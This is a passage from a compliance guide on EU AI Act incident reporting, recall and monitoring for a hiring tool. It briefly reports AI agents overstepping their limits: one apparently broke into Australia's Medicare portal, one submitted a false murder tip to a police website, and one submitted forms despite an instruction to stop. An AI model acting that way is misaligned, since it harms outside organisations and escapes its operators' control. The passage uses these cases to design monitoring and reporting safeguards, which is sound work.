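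A substantial modification is the hardest of these to recognise, because it depends partly on what the provider planned for in its original conformity assessment. Adding video scores clearly qualifies, while correcting a spelling mistake on the screen does not. Replacing the language model may or may not qualify. If the company expects to replace it every year, it can describe the replacement in the original assessment, along with the tests that any new model must pass. A replacement that stays within those limits would probably not be substantial.

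Small changes can add up unnoticed. If six releases each widen the age gap by half a percentage point, each looks harmless compared with the one before, but together they widen it by three points. The company should therefore compare each release with both the previous version and the version it originally assessed.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems, and the Code of Practice sets similar ones for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident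 or, under the Code, of its model's involvement.

| Event | High-risk system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, for example the same unlawful practice in three member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's parameters | No separate deadline | 5 days |
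| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

A provider of a high-risk system reports an incident to the authority of the country where it occurred. A company that builds its hiring tool on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead, under a rule the European Union added in 2026. Signatories of the Code also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They keep the records for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute.

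It is hard to decide when discrimination by a hiring tool counts as a serious incident. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits the reporting duty to breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had still not published the final guidance in the summer of 2026.

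The draft leaves much open about the six employers. An upper limit on experience may be indirect age discrimination, unless an employer can justify it. The draft excludes incidents that result from wrong and unexpected use, but the company can hardly call this use unexpected, because its own list of misuse already includes recruiters who rewrite the criteria until older applicants drop out. It is unclear whether 55 extra rejections in a month count as "large scale". If the six employers are in three countries, an authority might see a widespread infringement, which would cut the deadline from 15 days to two.

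The company can avoid most of this uncertainty by reporting early. Article 73(5) allows an incomplete first report, so the risk lead could send one page within two days of the finding and add the analysis later. The company might spend a few hours on an unnecessary report, but it would avoid risking a fine for a late one.

The EU AI Act's reporting duty may not cover some incidents involving general-purpose models. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A model provider can commit in its Framework to report any incident in which its models harm outsiders, including during tests, even if the Act does not require it.

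### Correcting, withdrawing or recalling a system

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, so new employers could not buy the tool. A recall also applies to existing customers. Because software can't be physically returned, recalling it usually means switching it off.

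The provider must tell its customers what it has done. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also inform the authorities and investigate the cause with the customer who reported the problem.

The choice depends on how far the fault extends and how quickly the company can fix it. For the experience limit, the company only needs to block the criterion, tell all 40 employers why, and ask the six to look again at the 555 rejected applications. If the supplier's model had caused the rise and no earlier version were available, the company would have to switch off scoring everywhere until it found a replacement.

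After a serious incident, Article 73(6) requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission counts software updates, changed settings and modified log files among the alterations to consider. A company that rushed out a fix to comply with another article could therefore breach this one. However, it does not have to wait for the authorities' permission. The example company can save a complete copy of the tool, its settings and its logs, then notify the authority and make the change, all on the same day.

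### Two incidents that came to light late

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, gives this sequence:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
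|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers the breach while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

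Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the government too.

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. A reporting deadline would not have shortened it, because the count starts only when the company becomes aware. A five-day limit like the one in the Code would have brought the email forward by about three weeks, but not by the eight weeks that the breach went unnoticed. A plan therefore needs a time limit for detection as well as one for reporting. For a company that runs agents, the two clauses might read:

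> Within one working day of each run, an engineer compares the addresses the agent contacted with the list of permitted addresses. Within 24 hours of discovering unauthorised access, the risk lead phones the affected organisation's security contact, sends the known facts in writing, and keeps calling until someone confirms that they have read them.

In the second case, on 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but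 the police objected that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", as quoted in Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Monitoring has to include permitted actions that affect outsiders, such as sending messages, submitting forms and placing orders. An alarm for unauthorised access would have missed this message, because anyone may use the form, and Anthropic could not have relied on the police to complain about something that looked like ordinary spam.

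Anderson describes a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. An instruction to stop is therefore a weak measure by itself. Under its plan, the example company could block the testing agent's browser from submitting forms outside the test site and have an engineer read the list of blocked attempts every morning. If a form gets through, the plan should require the company to tell the recipient within a day, even if the content seems harmless, because the recipient may be acting on it.

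### What monitoring misses

Employers see many failures before the company does, but they have reasons not to report them. Reporting takes time, and a report could become evidence against the employer if a rejected applicant sues. The company should therefore collect outcomes automatically and phone a few employers each month, so that it depends as little as possible on voluntary reports.

A company can also use two sources to estimate roughly how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose complaints reveal 12 faults in a quarter, phone calls reveal 10, and three faults appear in both lists. If the sources are independent, the total is about 12 × 10 ÷ 3 = 40. The company knows of 19, so about 21 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because obvious faults tend to appear in both lists, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

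When an employer does report a serious incident, the company has to answer quickly. The European Commission's draft gives deployers 24 hours to inform the provider. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the provider's duties under Article 73 pass to the deployer. The company could miss that deadline if nobody reads the support inbox between Friday evening and Monday morning, so someone has to be on call at weekends.

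Privacy law limits how much the company can log. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but the company does not need full CVs for most monitoring. It can replace names with codes and keep the score, label, version and age band. After a year, it can reduce these records to monthly totals for each employer.

Age is relatively easy to monitor, but health and ethnicity are harder because EU law gives such data special protection. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendment, allows providers to process it in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The company should first try fictitious CVs. If these cannot answer the question, it could offer applicants a voluntary survey, store the answers separately and delete them after the analysis. People who volunteer may differ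 from those who don't, so a survey that finds no sign of bias is weaker evidence than one that does.

Rejected applicants, who never see their scores, are the least likely to report a fault. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, but they have to ask the employer for it, and few will know they can. The company could give employers a standard sentence for rejection emails, saying that a tool helped rank the applications and linking to a complaint form that goes to both the company and the employer.

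It should also look for wrongful rejections that nobody complains about. Each month, two experienced recruiters could reread a sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's labels. If 2,050 of the 160,000 rejections a year are wrongful, a random sample of 200 would contain only two or three of them, so the sample should include extra applications from just below the cut-off and from groups that the tool has treated badly before. If the recruiters find a good candidate, the company can tell the employer while the vacancy is still open.
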